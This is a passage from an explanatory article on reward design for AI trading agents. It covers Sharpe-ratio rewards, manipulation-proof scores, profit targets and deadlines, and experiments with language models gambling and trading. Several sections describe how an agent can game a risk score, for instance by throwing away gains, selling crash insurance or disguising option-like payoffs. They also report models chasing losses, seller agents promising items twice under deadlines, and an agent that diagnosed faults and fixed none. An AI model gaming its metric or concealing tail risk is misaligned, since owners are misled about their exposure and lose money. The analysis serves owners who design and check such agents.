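The decay rate η sets how quickly old returns lose their influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses about 1/252 for daily returns, which gives the averages a memory of roughly one trading year. The variance is *B* − *A*², so the running Sharpe ratio is *A* divided by the square root of *B* − *A*². The reward is the rate at which this ratio changes as η increases from zero. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, write it out as

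*D*ₜ = [*B*ₜ₋₁(*R*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁) − ½*A*ₜ₋₁(*R*ₜ² − *B*ₜ₋₁)] / (*B*ₜ₋₁ − *A*ₜ₋₁²)^(3/2).

The first term, *B*ₜ₋₁(*R*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁), is positive when the new return beats the recent average. The second term penalises volatility. *R*ₜ² − *B*ₜ₋₁ is positive after any unusually large move, up or down, and the term then reduces the reward as long as the average return is positive. The denominator is the variance to the power of 1.5, which puts the result on the scale of a Sharpe ratio and makes the same surprise count for more after a period of low volatility.

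The table shows the reward for an agent whose returns have averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 2%.

| This month's return | Reward |
|---|---|
| −3% | −2.75 |
| 0% | −0.31 |
| 1% | +0.25 |
| 5% | +1.25 |
| 11% | −1.00 |

An exactly average month earns a small positive reward because it makes the record steadier. A gain of 11% gets a penalty because it adds more to the measured volatility than to the average. For this agent, the reward peaks at a return of 5% and turns negative above about 9.5%. An agent trained this way learns to avoid very large gains as well as losses. Liu and Yang also give a per-step version of the Sortino ratio, in which a larger gain always earns a higher reward. They use it because maximum drawdown is awkward to turn into a per-step reward.

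The formula can also produce enormous rewards when the agent's returns hardly vary, because the denominator approaches zero. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) sets a minimum variance to prevent this and subtracts a further penalty whenever the drawdown deepens.

Moody and Saffell trained a system on the differential Sharpe ratio to choose each month between betting on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, betting against it, and holding Treasury bills. They retrained it every year on the previous 20 years of data and tested it from 1970 to 1994, with a cost of 0.5% per trade. Trading on the majority vote of 30 trained copies gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for holding the index. A system that used a different learning method reached 0.63. The two systems also had different neural networks, so it's unclear from this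 test how much of the improvement came from the reward.

The differential ratio only approximates the Sharpe ratio. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that an agent maximising the approximation may not maximise the exact ratio, and offers a method that optimises the exact ratio over the whole record.

### The ratio does not set the stake

Staking twice as much in the running example doubles both the average return and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same, as does the Sortino ratio.

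| Stake | Average return per bet | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Sortino ratio | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0018 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0001 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 39.8% | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0448 |

An agent told to maximise the Sharpe ratio has no reason to prefer a 2% stake to a 40% one. After 55 wins in 100 bets, a 2% stake would turn $10,000 into about $11,970, while a 40% stake would leave $113.

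In Smetters and Zhang's account, the ratio is used to choose the best risky portfolio, and a financial planner who knows the client then decides how much money to put into it. A trading agent usually does both jobs, so an owner who gives it only the ratio hasn't told it how much to invest. The owner can specify the amount separately, for example as a fraction of the Kelly stake, or use mean-variance utility as the goal, which, unlike the ratio, depends on the amount invested.

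### Gaming the ratio with rare large losses

The Sharpe ratio can be higher for a strategy that is worse in every respect an owner cares about. Smetters and Zhang repeat an example by the finance researcher Stewart Hodges, in which two investments have identical returns except in the best 1% of cases, when the first gains 35% and the second gains 45%. Nobody would choose the first, but its Sharpe ratio is 0.500 and the second's is 0.493. The extra ten percentage points raise the standard deviation by proportionally more than the average return, so an agent with the second investment could improve its score by throwing the extra gain away.

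An agent can raise its risk-adjusted score by selling its chance of large gains and accepting a small chance of large losses. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that the strategy with the highest possible Sharpe ratio, without any skill at forecasting, is to sell options, contracts that work like insurance against large market moves. The seller collects a regular premium and pays out heavily when a large move comes, so its record shows modest, regular profits and an occasional large loss.

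Consider a strategy that gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the other 2%. Its average return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22% a month.

The chance of seeing no loss in two years is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. In that case $10,000 grows to about $12,700. The standard deviation, downside deviation and maximum drawdown are all zero, so the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios are infinite. The true CVaR at the 5% level is a loss of about 23%, but an agent that estimated it from the two-year record would find no loss. If there is exactly one bad month in the two years, the owner ends with about half of the original $10,000.

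An agent on a prediction market can produce this pattern, without trading options, by staking 60% of its bankroll each month on a contract that costs 98.4 cents and pays $1 with probability 0.98. The contract looks nearly certain to pay and is overpriced by only 0.4 cents.

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to build a realistic example, an imaginary fund he called Capital Decimation Partners.

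| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund's whole strategy was to sell put options, which pay the buyer if the S&P 500 falls below a set level, in this case about 7% below its current value. It needed no forecasts. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default shook markets, then made 27% in October as prices recovered. Lo argues that such a strategy usually has a low standard deviation, so a method that allocates money by standard deviation will give it too much. He thinks selling this kind of insurance can be reasonable. Reinsurers do it for a living, but they know what they could lose and keep reserves to cover it.

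Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The fund appears to have sold put options as part of its strategy, and its manager said it could lose money only if the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

Banning options wouldn't solve the problem. *Risk Measurement of Investments* (2004) notes that some authors would forbid certain strategies when the Sharpe ratio is used to measure performance, but Lo's second imaginary fund shows how an agent could get around such a ban. The fund trades only shares and cash, buying more of a stock as the price falls and selling as it rises. In one week the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Each trade looks like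 ordinary bargain-hunting, but together the trades reproduce the payoff from selling a put option.

An agent can also game the score by changing its risk partway through a scoring period. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes managers who, after a lucky start, move everything into risk-free assets to protect their ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues find that the best response to a poor start is to increase leverage. An agent that learned this would take its largest risks just after losing money.

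### The manipulation-proof measure

In 2007 the same four researchers, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, published a score designed to resist these tricks. Rácz gives the formula as

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δ*t*) × ln[ (1/*T*) × Σ ((1 + *r*ₜ) / (1 + *r*ᶠₜ))^(1 − ρ) ].

Here *r*ₜ is the return in period *t*, *r*ᶠₜ is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods, Δ*t* is the length of each period in years, and the sum runs over all the periods. The owner's aversion to risk is ρ, which the four researchers set between 2 and 4. The result Θ is an annual rate, and the owner should value the record as much as a guaranteed return of Θ above the risk-free rate.

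With ρ = 3, each period contributes the inverse square of its growth factor. If the risk-free rate is zero, a month with a 1% gain contributes 1/1.01², or 0.98, and one with a 60% loss contributes 1/0.4², or 6.25. The factor in front is negative, so a large contribution lowers the score. Over a long run, the strategy that gains 1% in most months scores −0.49, the same score as a certain loss of 39% a year.

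A higher return always raises the score, so throwing away a gain never helps. Each further gain adds less to the score, so extra leverage eventually lowers it. The score is a sum with a separate term for each period, so an agent gains nothing by changing its risk merely because it started well or badly.

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, this score also determines the best stake. In the running example, that stake is 5% of the bankroll with ρ = 2, 3.3% with ρ = 3 and 2.5% with ρ = 4, so the recommended range runs from half Kelly to quarter Kelly. As ρ approaches 1, the score becomes the growth rate and the best stake rises to the full Kelly stake of 10%. The owner has to choose ρ. Smetters and Zhang prove that, when returns can follow any distribution, no score ranks investments correctly for everyone without taking account of their attitude to risk.

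Despite its name, the manipulation-proof measure can only penalise losses that appear in the data. After two years without a bad month, the strategy above scores +0.12, the same as a safe return of 12.7% a year. On Lo's monthly figures, with ρ = 3, Capital Decimation Partners scores more than 20 percentage points a year above the S&P 500, because no crash large enough to ruin it occurred between 1992 and 1999. An agent that trains on such a period can't learn about the crash from any reward based on its returns.

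A related statistic, the *doubt ratio*, flags records that look too good. It measures how risk-averse an investor would have to be to find a fund unattractive. Rácz reports that a 2010 study of 1,710 hedge funds found 34 with ratios above 150, and other tests for manipulated returns flagged 80% of those. But the doubt ratio would also have missed Capital Decimation Partners, whose ratio is only about 20.

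An owner who pays an agent's developer a share of the profits has a harder problem. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any scheme that pays for good performance, even one that postpones payments, takes back bonuses or fines managers for losses.

### How rewards compare in recent experiments

*AllocFlow* (November 2026) compares four rewards by using each to further train the same portfolio-trading agent, which had first learned by imitation.

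| Training reward | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 51.4% | 12.8% | 2.19 |
| Cumulative return | 60.6% | 16.8% | 2.15 |
| Average return | 58.4% | 17.2% | 2.05 |
| "Risk-adjusted return" | −10.6% | 28.6% | −0.48 |

Training on the Sharpe ratio reduced the drawdown by four percentage points and the return by nine. An owner could have got much of that protection more simply by taking the agent trained on cumulative return and making each of its positions 15% smaller. Its return would then have been about the same as the Sharpe-trained agent's, and its drawdown about 14%. The agent trained on the reward called "risk-adjusted return" did worst on both return and risk.

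Another experiment, *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026), trained an agent that sells options on the S&P 500 and decides when to close the positions. The full reward included a CVaR penalty. Over five training runs, removing the penalty raised the average return from 35.6% to 36.8% and the maximum drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%. The return varied by nearly three percentage points between runs under the full reward, so neither change means much. Because the penalty is meant to discourage catastrophic losses, a test with a maximum drawdown of about 4% can't show whether it works.

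A Sharpe-based reward may improve an agent's performance without making it more cautious. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) found that agents trained on raw profit performed poorly, and that a reward based on the Sharpe ratio made them much better but no more averse to risk. The paper attributes the improvement to dividing by the recent standard deviation, which keeps rewards on a similar scale in calm and volatile markets and so makes learning easier.

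Random variation can exceed differences of this size. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a language model that trades directly can have a Sharpe ratio anywhere from −1 to +2 across repeated runs on the same market data, and a single run's ratio means little without a long record. A high ratio may also come from a rising market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that no language-model agent's returns significantly exceeded what its market exposure explained, and that a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

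### Rewarding correct forecasts

Since bad forecasts caused most of the losses in the football simulation, a designer might reward the agent for good forecasts and ignore risk. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) tried this in *The Losing Winner* with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Each day the model received Bitcoin's price, trading volume and some technical indicators, and predicted whether the next day's market would be bullish, bearish or flat. The researchers first trained it on past examples with the correct answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

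The trained model classified days much more accurately than the original model but earned a lower return when both traded in a simulation. Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price moves. A correct call earned the same reward whether Bitcoin moved 1% or 15% that day. A trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 15% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses 7% overall.

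This doesn't contradict the link between accuracy and profit in the football simulation. Grady and colleagues measured accuracy there by log loss against the market's odds, whereas counting correct labels ignores both the probability and the price. *The Losing Winner* tested one small model on one asset, so it shows that better forecasts can accompany worse trading, but not how often this happens.

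*Trade-R1* (2026) kept the profit reward and added a check of the language model's reasoning. It trained one version of the model only on how far its stock picks beat the market index over ten days, and others on that return combined with the check. On American stocks from July to October 2025, the best version with the check returned 15.3%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95, and beat the version trained on returns alone on both measures. The figures are averages over five training runs, but they cover only four months.

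Designers can also improve trading without changing the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept a prediction-market agent's forecasts fixed and replayed its trades with explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. The results improved substantially, though the sample was modest.

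## Profit targets, deadlines and rankings

Many owners would rather set a profit target than choose a score for the agent to maximise. "Double the account by Friday" is a different goal from "grow the account", although it sounds like a more precise version of it. If the account starts at $10,000, profit beyond $20,000 adds nothing towards the target, and finishing with $19,999 counts as the same failure as finishing with nothing.

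Suppose the agent in the running example has $19,999 and time for one more bet. It can stake $1 or everything, and either bet gives it a 55% chance of reaching the target. The $1 bet risks almost nothing, but the instruction gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

### Bold play and timid play

In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how a gambler should bet to reach a fixed sum. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their results for even-money bets, where the gambler plays until she reaches the target or has nothing left. In *timid play* she stakes the same small amount every time. In *bold play* she stakes her whole bankroll, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

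If each bet wins with probability *p*, the bankroll is worth *x* stakes and the target *a* stakes, the chance of reaching the target with constant stakes is

(*r*ˣ − 1) / (*r*ᵃ − 1), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When *p* is exactly one half, the chance is *x*/*a*. The table applies this to an agent trying to turn $10,000 into $20,000. A bet on red at an American roulette wheel wins 18 times in 38.

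| Stake on each bet | Roulette (18/38) | Fair coin (0.50) | Running example (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 47% | 50% | 55% |
| $5,000 | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 26% | 50% | 88% |
| $100 | 3 in 100,000 | 50% | almost certain |

At roulette, each dollar staked loses about five cents on average, so the best plan is to stake as few dollars in total as possible. A single $10,000 bet costs $526 on average. With $100 bets, the gambler places about 1,900 of them before the game ends and loses nearly the whole bankroll on average. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfair. When the odds favour the gambler, the smallest allowed stake gives the best chance of reaching the target.

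An agent with a target should therefore take the most risk when it has no edge. The objectives in the earlier sections have the opposite effect, since an agent that maximises growth, for example, stakes nothing without an edge. An agent can also pursue a target without knowing whether it has an edge. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies whose chance of reaching the target is close to the best possible, whatever the true probability of winning each bet.

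A modest target makes the danger harder to see. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and asks for $5,000 profit, and the agent trades at fair prices with no edge. Under bold play, the agent stakes $5,000. If it loses, it stakes the remaining $5,000 to get back to $10,000 and start again. It has a two in three chance of reaching $15,000 and a one in three chance of losing everything. With a target of $1,000 profit, it succeeds 91% of the time. Most owners would see their agent meet its goal and might mistake that for skill, as investors did with the funds that sold insurance against crashes.

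A per-bet cap doesn't fix this by itself. When the limit divides evenly into the target, bold play up to the limit is still the best strategy in an unfair game. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, cite this as a known result and show that bold play may not be best for some other limits. With a $500 cap at roulette, the agent would double its money only 11% of the time and otherwise lose everything, because it would place about 300 unfavourable bets instead of one.

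### What a deadline adds

The agent in the running example has an edge, so with unlimited time it could bet $100 at a time and almost certainly double its money. That would take about 1,000 bets on average, which the Friday deadline rules out.

With three bets left, the best plan is to stake $5,000 first. If the agent wins, it has $15,000 and stakes another $5,000 to try to reach $20,000. If it loses, it has $5,000 and stakes all of it. If it is back at $10,000 for the last bet, it stakes everything. The agent ends with $20,000 if it wins at least two of the three bets and with nothing otherwise. For any odd number of bets, it can similarly size its stakes so that it reaches the target if it wins more than half of them.

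| Bets left, with the bankroll still at $10,000 | Best stake | Best chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | $804 | 84% |
| 19 | $1,855 | 67% |
| 9 | $2,734 | 62% |
| 5 | $3,750 | 59% |
| 3 | $5,000 | 57% |
| 1 | $10,000 | 55% |

With 99 bets left, the best stake is slightly below the Kelly stake of $1,000. But an agent that makes no progress has to raise its stakes as the deadline approaches, and every run that misses the target ends with nothing. An agent that instead staked 10% of its bankroll on all 99 bets would finish with $20,000 or more only about 42% of the time, but it would still have at least $5,000 in almost nine runs out of ten.

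The best stakes in the table are the same for any winning probability above one half. The agent should bet the same way at 0.51 as at 0.55, although at 0.51 its chance of doubling the money in 99 bets is only 58%. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, proved a general version of this for an investor who can trade a single stock continuously. The best strategy doesn't depend on the stock's average return and is equivalent to buying a *digital option*, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise. The contracts in the running example have the same all-or-nothing payoff.

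Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, give the highest achievable chance of success as

Φ(θ√*T* + Φ⁻¹(*c*/*g*)).

Here *c* is the starting money, *g* is the target discounted at the risk-free rate, *T* is the time in years, θ is the asset's annual Sharpe ratio, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the risk-free rate is zero, an investor who wants to double the money has *c*/*g* = ½, so the second term is zero. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the best chance of doubling the money is 69% over a year but only 53% over a week, so even an agent that trades perfectly has a 47% chance of losing everything within the week.

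The strategy is worse in real markets. Krabichler and Wunsch note that it needs unlimited credit, because the position can become enormous when the price is near the critical level just before the deadline. An investor who can adjust the position only at intervals may then lose far more than they started with.

One advantage of a target over maximising growth is that it sets a point at which the agent can stop taking risks. Krabichler and Wunsch followed an investor who started with $100, wanted $175 within four years, and could hold American shares or safe bonds without borrowing. In one of three historical periods the investor missed the goal, and in another barely reached it. In the third, the investor reached the necessary sum early and moved into bonds, while an investor who maximised growth stayed in shares and lost money when they fell in 2022. Browne also defends such strategies in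 *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* (1999), though he warns of "substantial investment risk".

An owner might try to soften the target by telling the agent to minimise the expected shortfall, so that missing by $1 counts less than missing by $10,000. Krabichler and Wunsch prove that this leads to the same all-or-nothing strategy. Below the target, every dollar now counts equally, so the agent maximises expected profit until it gets there. What does help is penalising large shortfalls more than proportionally. If the agent has $10,000, a target of $20,000 and one bet left, these are the best stakes:

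| What the agent minimises | Best stake |
|---|---|
| Chance of missing the target | $10,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $10,000 |
| Expected squared shortfall | $1,000 |

A drawback of the squared version is that the agent bets more as it gets poorer, whereas a Kelly bettor bets less. The agent stakes 10% of its distance from the target, so after losing $1,000 it stakes $1,100.

### Language models that choose their own targets

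These calculations assume that the agent keeps to the target and stops once it gets there. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025; published at NeurIPS in 2026) tested what language models do when they set the target themselves. "Addiction" here refers to behaviour such as chasing losses and raising goals, and the paper does not claim that models feel cravings.

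Six models played two gambling games, each starting with $100. Four were commercial models (Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini), and two were small models with openly available weights (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). In the investment game, the model could leave with its money at any time or choose one of three gambles. For the two open models, the first gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, the second paid 3.6 times a quarter of the time, and the third paid nine times a tenth of the time. Each lost ten cents per dollar on average, so the riskier gambles offered no extra return and the best decision was to leave at once.

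In different prompts, Lee and colleagues told the models to set their own target amount and base their decisions on it, to maximise their reward, or to do both. Other prompts included neither instruction. Over 2,400 games with each kind of prompt, the models went bankrupt in about 19% of games when they weren't told to set a target and about 36% when they were. The instruction to maximise reward made almost no difference to either figure.

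| Model | Bankrupt, no goal prompt | Bankrupt, own goal | Raised its goal during play, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51% | 68% | 54% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 11% | 35% |

The effect is large in the four commercial models and small or absent in the two open ones. Many of the GPT models' answers broke off before the final decision, so the scoring program used the last option they mentioned. But the goal prompt also raised the bankruptcy rate from 34% to 53% in the Claude and Gemini games, where the answers were complete.

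Dubins and Savage would predict part of this. A model with $66 and a target of $100 can't reach the target by leaving, so it has a reason to keep gambling and to prefer riskier gambles. The models did choose the riskiest gamble more often when they had a goal. But a target should also make a player stop after reaching it, and the models often raised theirs instead. After doubling its money to $200, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would aim for "at least $500". The last column of the table uses a broad definition of a goal that includes phrases such as "reach $150". When Lee and colleagues counted only goals that the models stated outright, they found that the models raised them in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it.

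The other game was a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so players again lost ten cents per dollar on average. With a fixed $10 bet, the models went bankrupt in at most 3% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% (Gemma) to 72% (LLaMA). Models told to maximise reward went bankrupt more often in this game, so the instruction may be harmful in other settings even though it was harmless in the investment game.

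Larger bets might explain why free stakes led to more bankruptcies than fixed ones. To check, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum for both groups, but one had to stake the full amount every round and the other could stake anything up to it. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, free choice still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37 with $30, 22 with $50 and 45 with $70. These games used a prompt that combined the goal instruction, the reward instruction and three other additions. With the plain prompt, neither GPT model went bankrupt under either rule.

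The models with free choice usually bet less than the maximum but played for longer. At the $70 maximum, Gemini staked an average of $48 over about six rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games. When it had to stake the maximum, it played about three rounds and went bankrupt in 20%. Timid roulette players lose in a similar way, because betting small keeps them playing until their losses add up. Longer play explains only part of the gap. By the time each group had staked $200 in total, 34% of the games with free choice had ended in bankruptcy, compared with 18% of the games where the maximum stake was required.

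A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B separated the choice of a stake from the freedom to change it.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average rounds | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $68 |
| Model chooses one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | $37 |
| Model chooses a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $31 |
| Model chooses a new stake every round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31 |

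Nearly all the increase occurred when the model could change its stake each round. Lee and colleagues attribute it to loss chasing, since the model could choose a new stake after a loss. With a fixed stake, LLaMA usually stopped at its first loss or never bet. When it could change the stake, it always bet again after the first loss. The experiment doesn't fully separate chasing losses from continuing to play, but the result for an owner is much the same.

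In the two open models, Lee and colleagues also compared internal activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with cautious ones. Adding the difference to a model's activity as it decided raised its bets, and subtracting it lowered them. In Gemma, the goal prompt strengthened this effect.

Lee and colleagues reduced bankruptcies considerably by telling the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose their own stakes, up to a $70 maximum, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to zero in Gemma, and from 82% to 47% in LLaMA.

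All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody could win these games in the long run. An agent with a real edge, by contrast, has good reason to keep betting, and the Kelly rule requires it to revise its stake each round. The study therefore shows that a self-chosen target can be a poor stopping rule, but the size of the effect in a current trading agent is unknown.

No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though some studies have tested related behaviour. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine in different personas and left comparison with other models to future work. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models in a gambling task and found that the newer ones took more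 risks. Neither paper tested targets that the models chose themselves.

*BazaarBench* (2026) tested targets with a deadline, though its agents traded second-hand goods with one another. Agents with sales and purchase targets and a deadline closed 1,921 deals, against 1,457 for agents without them. The share of agents that met both targets rose only from 7% to 12%. The share of completed purchases linked to a failure by the seller also rose, from 14% to 19%, and nearly all of those under the deadline involved an item the seller had also promised to someone else. The problem grew in the simulated markets run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini but not in the one run on GPT-5.5.

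### When only the ranking counts

When an agent is told to finish first, the return it needs depends on how its competitors perform. Fund managers have long faced a similar target, because investors put new money into the funds at the top of the yearly rankings. In 1996 Brown, Harlow and Starks argued that managers who were behind at mid-year would take more risk to catch up, and found that they did. A later study by Busse, using daily returns, found no such increase.

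*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a contest in which only first place earns anything and each fund manager can change their level of risk halfway through. With three or more managers, everyone starts at maximum risk, because an early lead is valuable and second place is worth nothing. In the second half, those behind stay at maximum risk, while the leader reduces risk if the lead is large enough. The leader needs a bigger lead when there are more rivals, because there is a greater chance that one of them gets lucky.

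Their data on American funds from 1999 to 2022 fit the prediction about leaders. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those with the largest leads reduced it most. But trailing funds also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the model doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of trailing funds feared losing their jobs. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) describes a different model, in which funds that are ahead take more risk than those behind.

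A trading agent told only to finish first may gamble more than a human manager in the same position, because it has no job to lose. The AI company Nof1 tried such an instruction with real money in Alpha Arena, its public trading contest.

In the first season, in autumn 2025, six language models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states that their single goal was to maximise profit and loss, though they could also see their Sharpe ratio. The models chose their own stakes and leverage. In one trade that Nof1 reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought about $67,000 of bitcoin, more than six times the roughly $10,300 its account was worth. That trade made money, but Claude finished the season with $5,799. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the other final balances,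 which ranged from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5.

Nof1 also found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt had large effects on the models' behaviour. Season 1.5, which began on 19 November 2025, made the instructions part of the contest. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that eight models traded US stocks in four competitions, with $320,000 in total, or $10,000 for each model in each competition. *New Baseline* gave the models market news and a memory. The other three changed what they were supposed to pursue or how much risk they had to take:

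- *Monk Mode* told the models to preserve their capital, with limits on risk and less frequent trading.
- *Situational Awareness* showed each model its current rank. According to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that draws on Nof1's descriptions, the goal was to become number one instead of growing the account over the long term.
- *Max Leverage* forced the models to use high leverage on every trade. The same project gives it as 20 times for Nasdaq trades and ten times for the rest. At 20 times, a fall of 5% wipes out the money behind a position.

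The season ended on 3 December. Aigazine, an online news site, reports that Grok 4.20 won with a return of 12.11% over the two weeks, and that most models lost money. Grok 4.20 had entered as an unnamed "mystery model". In Aigazine's later standings, Grok's Situational Awareness account ranked first with a gain of about 35%, and four Grok accounts, one from each competition, were in the top six.

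These results are weak evidence that showing a model its rank improves its trading, because each model had only one account per competition and a single lucky position could decide the order. Even a very good strategy, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, needs about four years before its average return is two standard errors above zero. After two weeks it is only 0.2 standard errors above. If 32 accounts traded independently with no skill and an annual volatility of 40%, the best of them would typically finish two weeks with a gain of about 16%. A winner-takes-all contest also tends to reward whichever entrant took a large risk and got lucky.

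Nof1 acknowledged that its first season was short and its samples small, and said it didn't intend to name a permanent best model from a single run. Longer records give little evidence that such winners have an edge. Barton and colleagues followed their two fleets for six months in all and found no sign that either could predict the direction of prices. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, one run with Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.9% in the 2020 test period, but its estimated annual return after adjusting for exposure to the market and other common factors was −2.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

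A short contest is better suited to comparing behaviour. Each model makes many decisions in two weeks, so the organisers could measure whether models told to finish first place larger bets than models told to preserve capital, and whether models that fall behind raise their leverage. To separate the effect of the instruction from chance, they would need to run several accounts for each model in each competition over the same days.

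## Penalty in the objective or hard limit outside it

An owner who worries about large stakes can discourage them or forbid them. A *penalty* is an amount that the owner subtracts from the agent's objective when it takes a discouraged risk, so the agent still takes the risk if it expects to gain more than the penalty. A *hard limit* is a rule that code or a broker enforces and the agent can't override. For example, an owner could penalise stakes above 5% of the bankroll or have the broker reject them.

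### The case for pricing risk in the objective

Suppose an owner values money logarithmically and the agent's probabilities are correct. The agent's 10% stake in the running example is then already the best balance of growth and risk for that owner. A limit above 10%, such as 15%, would change nothing, and a lower limit would reduce growth. A limit of 5%, for example, would leave $14,554 instead of $16,501 after 55 wins in 100 bets. If the owner finds 10% too risky, the utility function must be wrong, and the remedy is to choose a more cautious one.

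Reinforcement learning has a general version of this view. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) quote Richard Sutton's claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. They set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the claim to hold. Sutton and three other researchers went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximising reward can account for every ability associated with intelligence. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reject the idea that a single number is enough.

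### The case for limits that ignore the agent's beliefs

The argument against limits assumes that the agent's probabilities are right, and in the football simulation they often weren't. Besides the 220% edge on Burnley, Grady and colleagues report a Kimi K2.5 run whose program calculated a 233% edge on Sheffield United, the league's bottom club, because it relied on the club's win rate since 1993. That run's bankroll fell from £220 to £40. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent systematically misjudged draws or outsiders.

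The most profitable Claude Opus 4.6 run shows how a limit can help. Its leaked backtest returned 9,858%, and an agent that trusted this figure would have had reason to bet heavily. But the run used quarter Kelly and capped stakes at 8% of the bankroll, and it ended the season in profit. Grady and colleagues credit its conservative stakes, though luck may also have helped.

A hard limit works even if the agent misjudges its own reliability. An agent with a single objective could allow for its own errors, and if it gave the market price enough weight, it would never believe in a 220% edge. But it would then need a reliable estimate of its own unreliability, and that estimate can be wrong too. Even an agent that correctly diagnoses its errors may not fix them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly identified faults in its forecasts, including a fixed 25% chance of a draw, but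 it corrected none of those faults.

### The constrained problem and the price of a limit

Researchers write a goal with a limit as a *constrained decision problem*. Let π be a policy, a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. *R*(π) is the policy's expected total reward and *C*(π) its expected total cost, where cost can be anything the owner wants to restrict, such as money staked. The problem is to

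maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

The standard way to solve it is to combine the two quantities in a *Lagrangian*:

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0.

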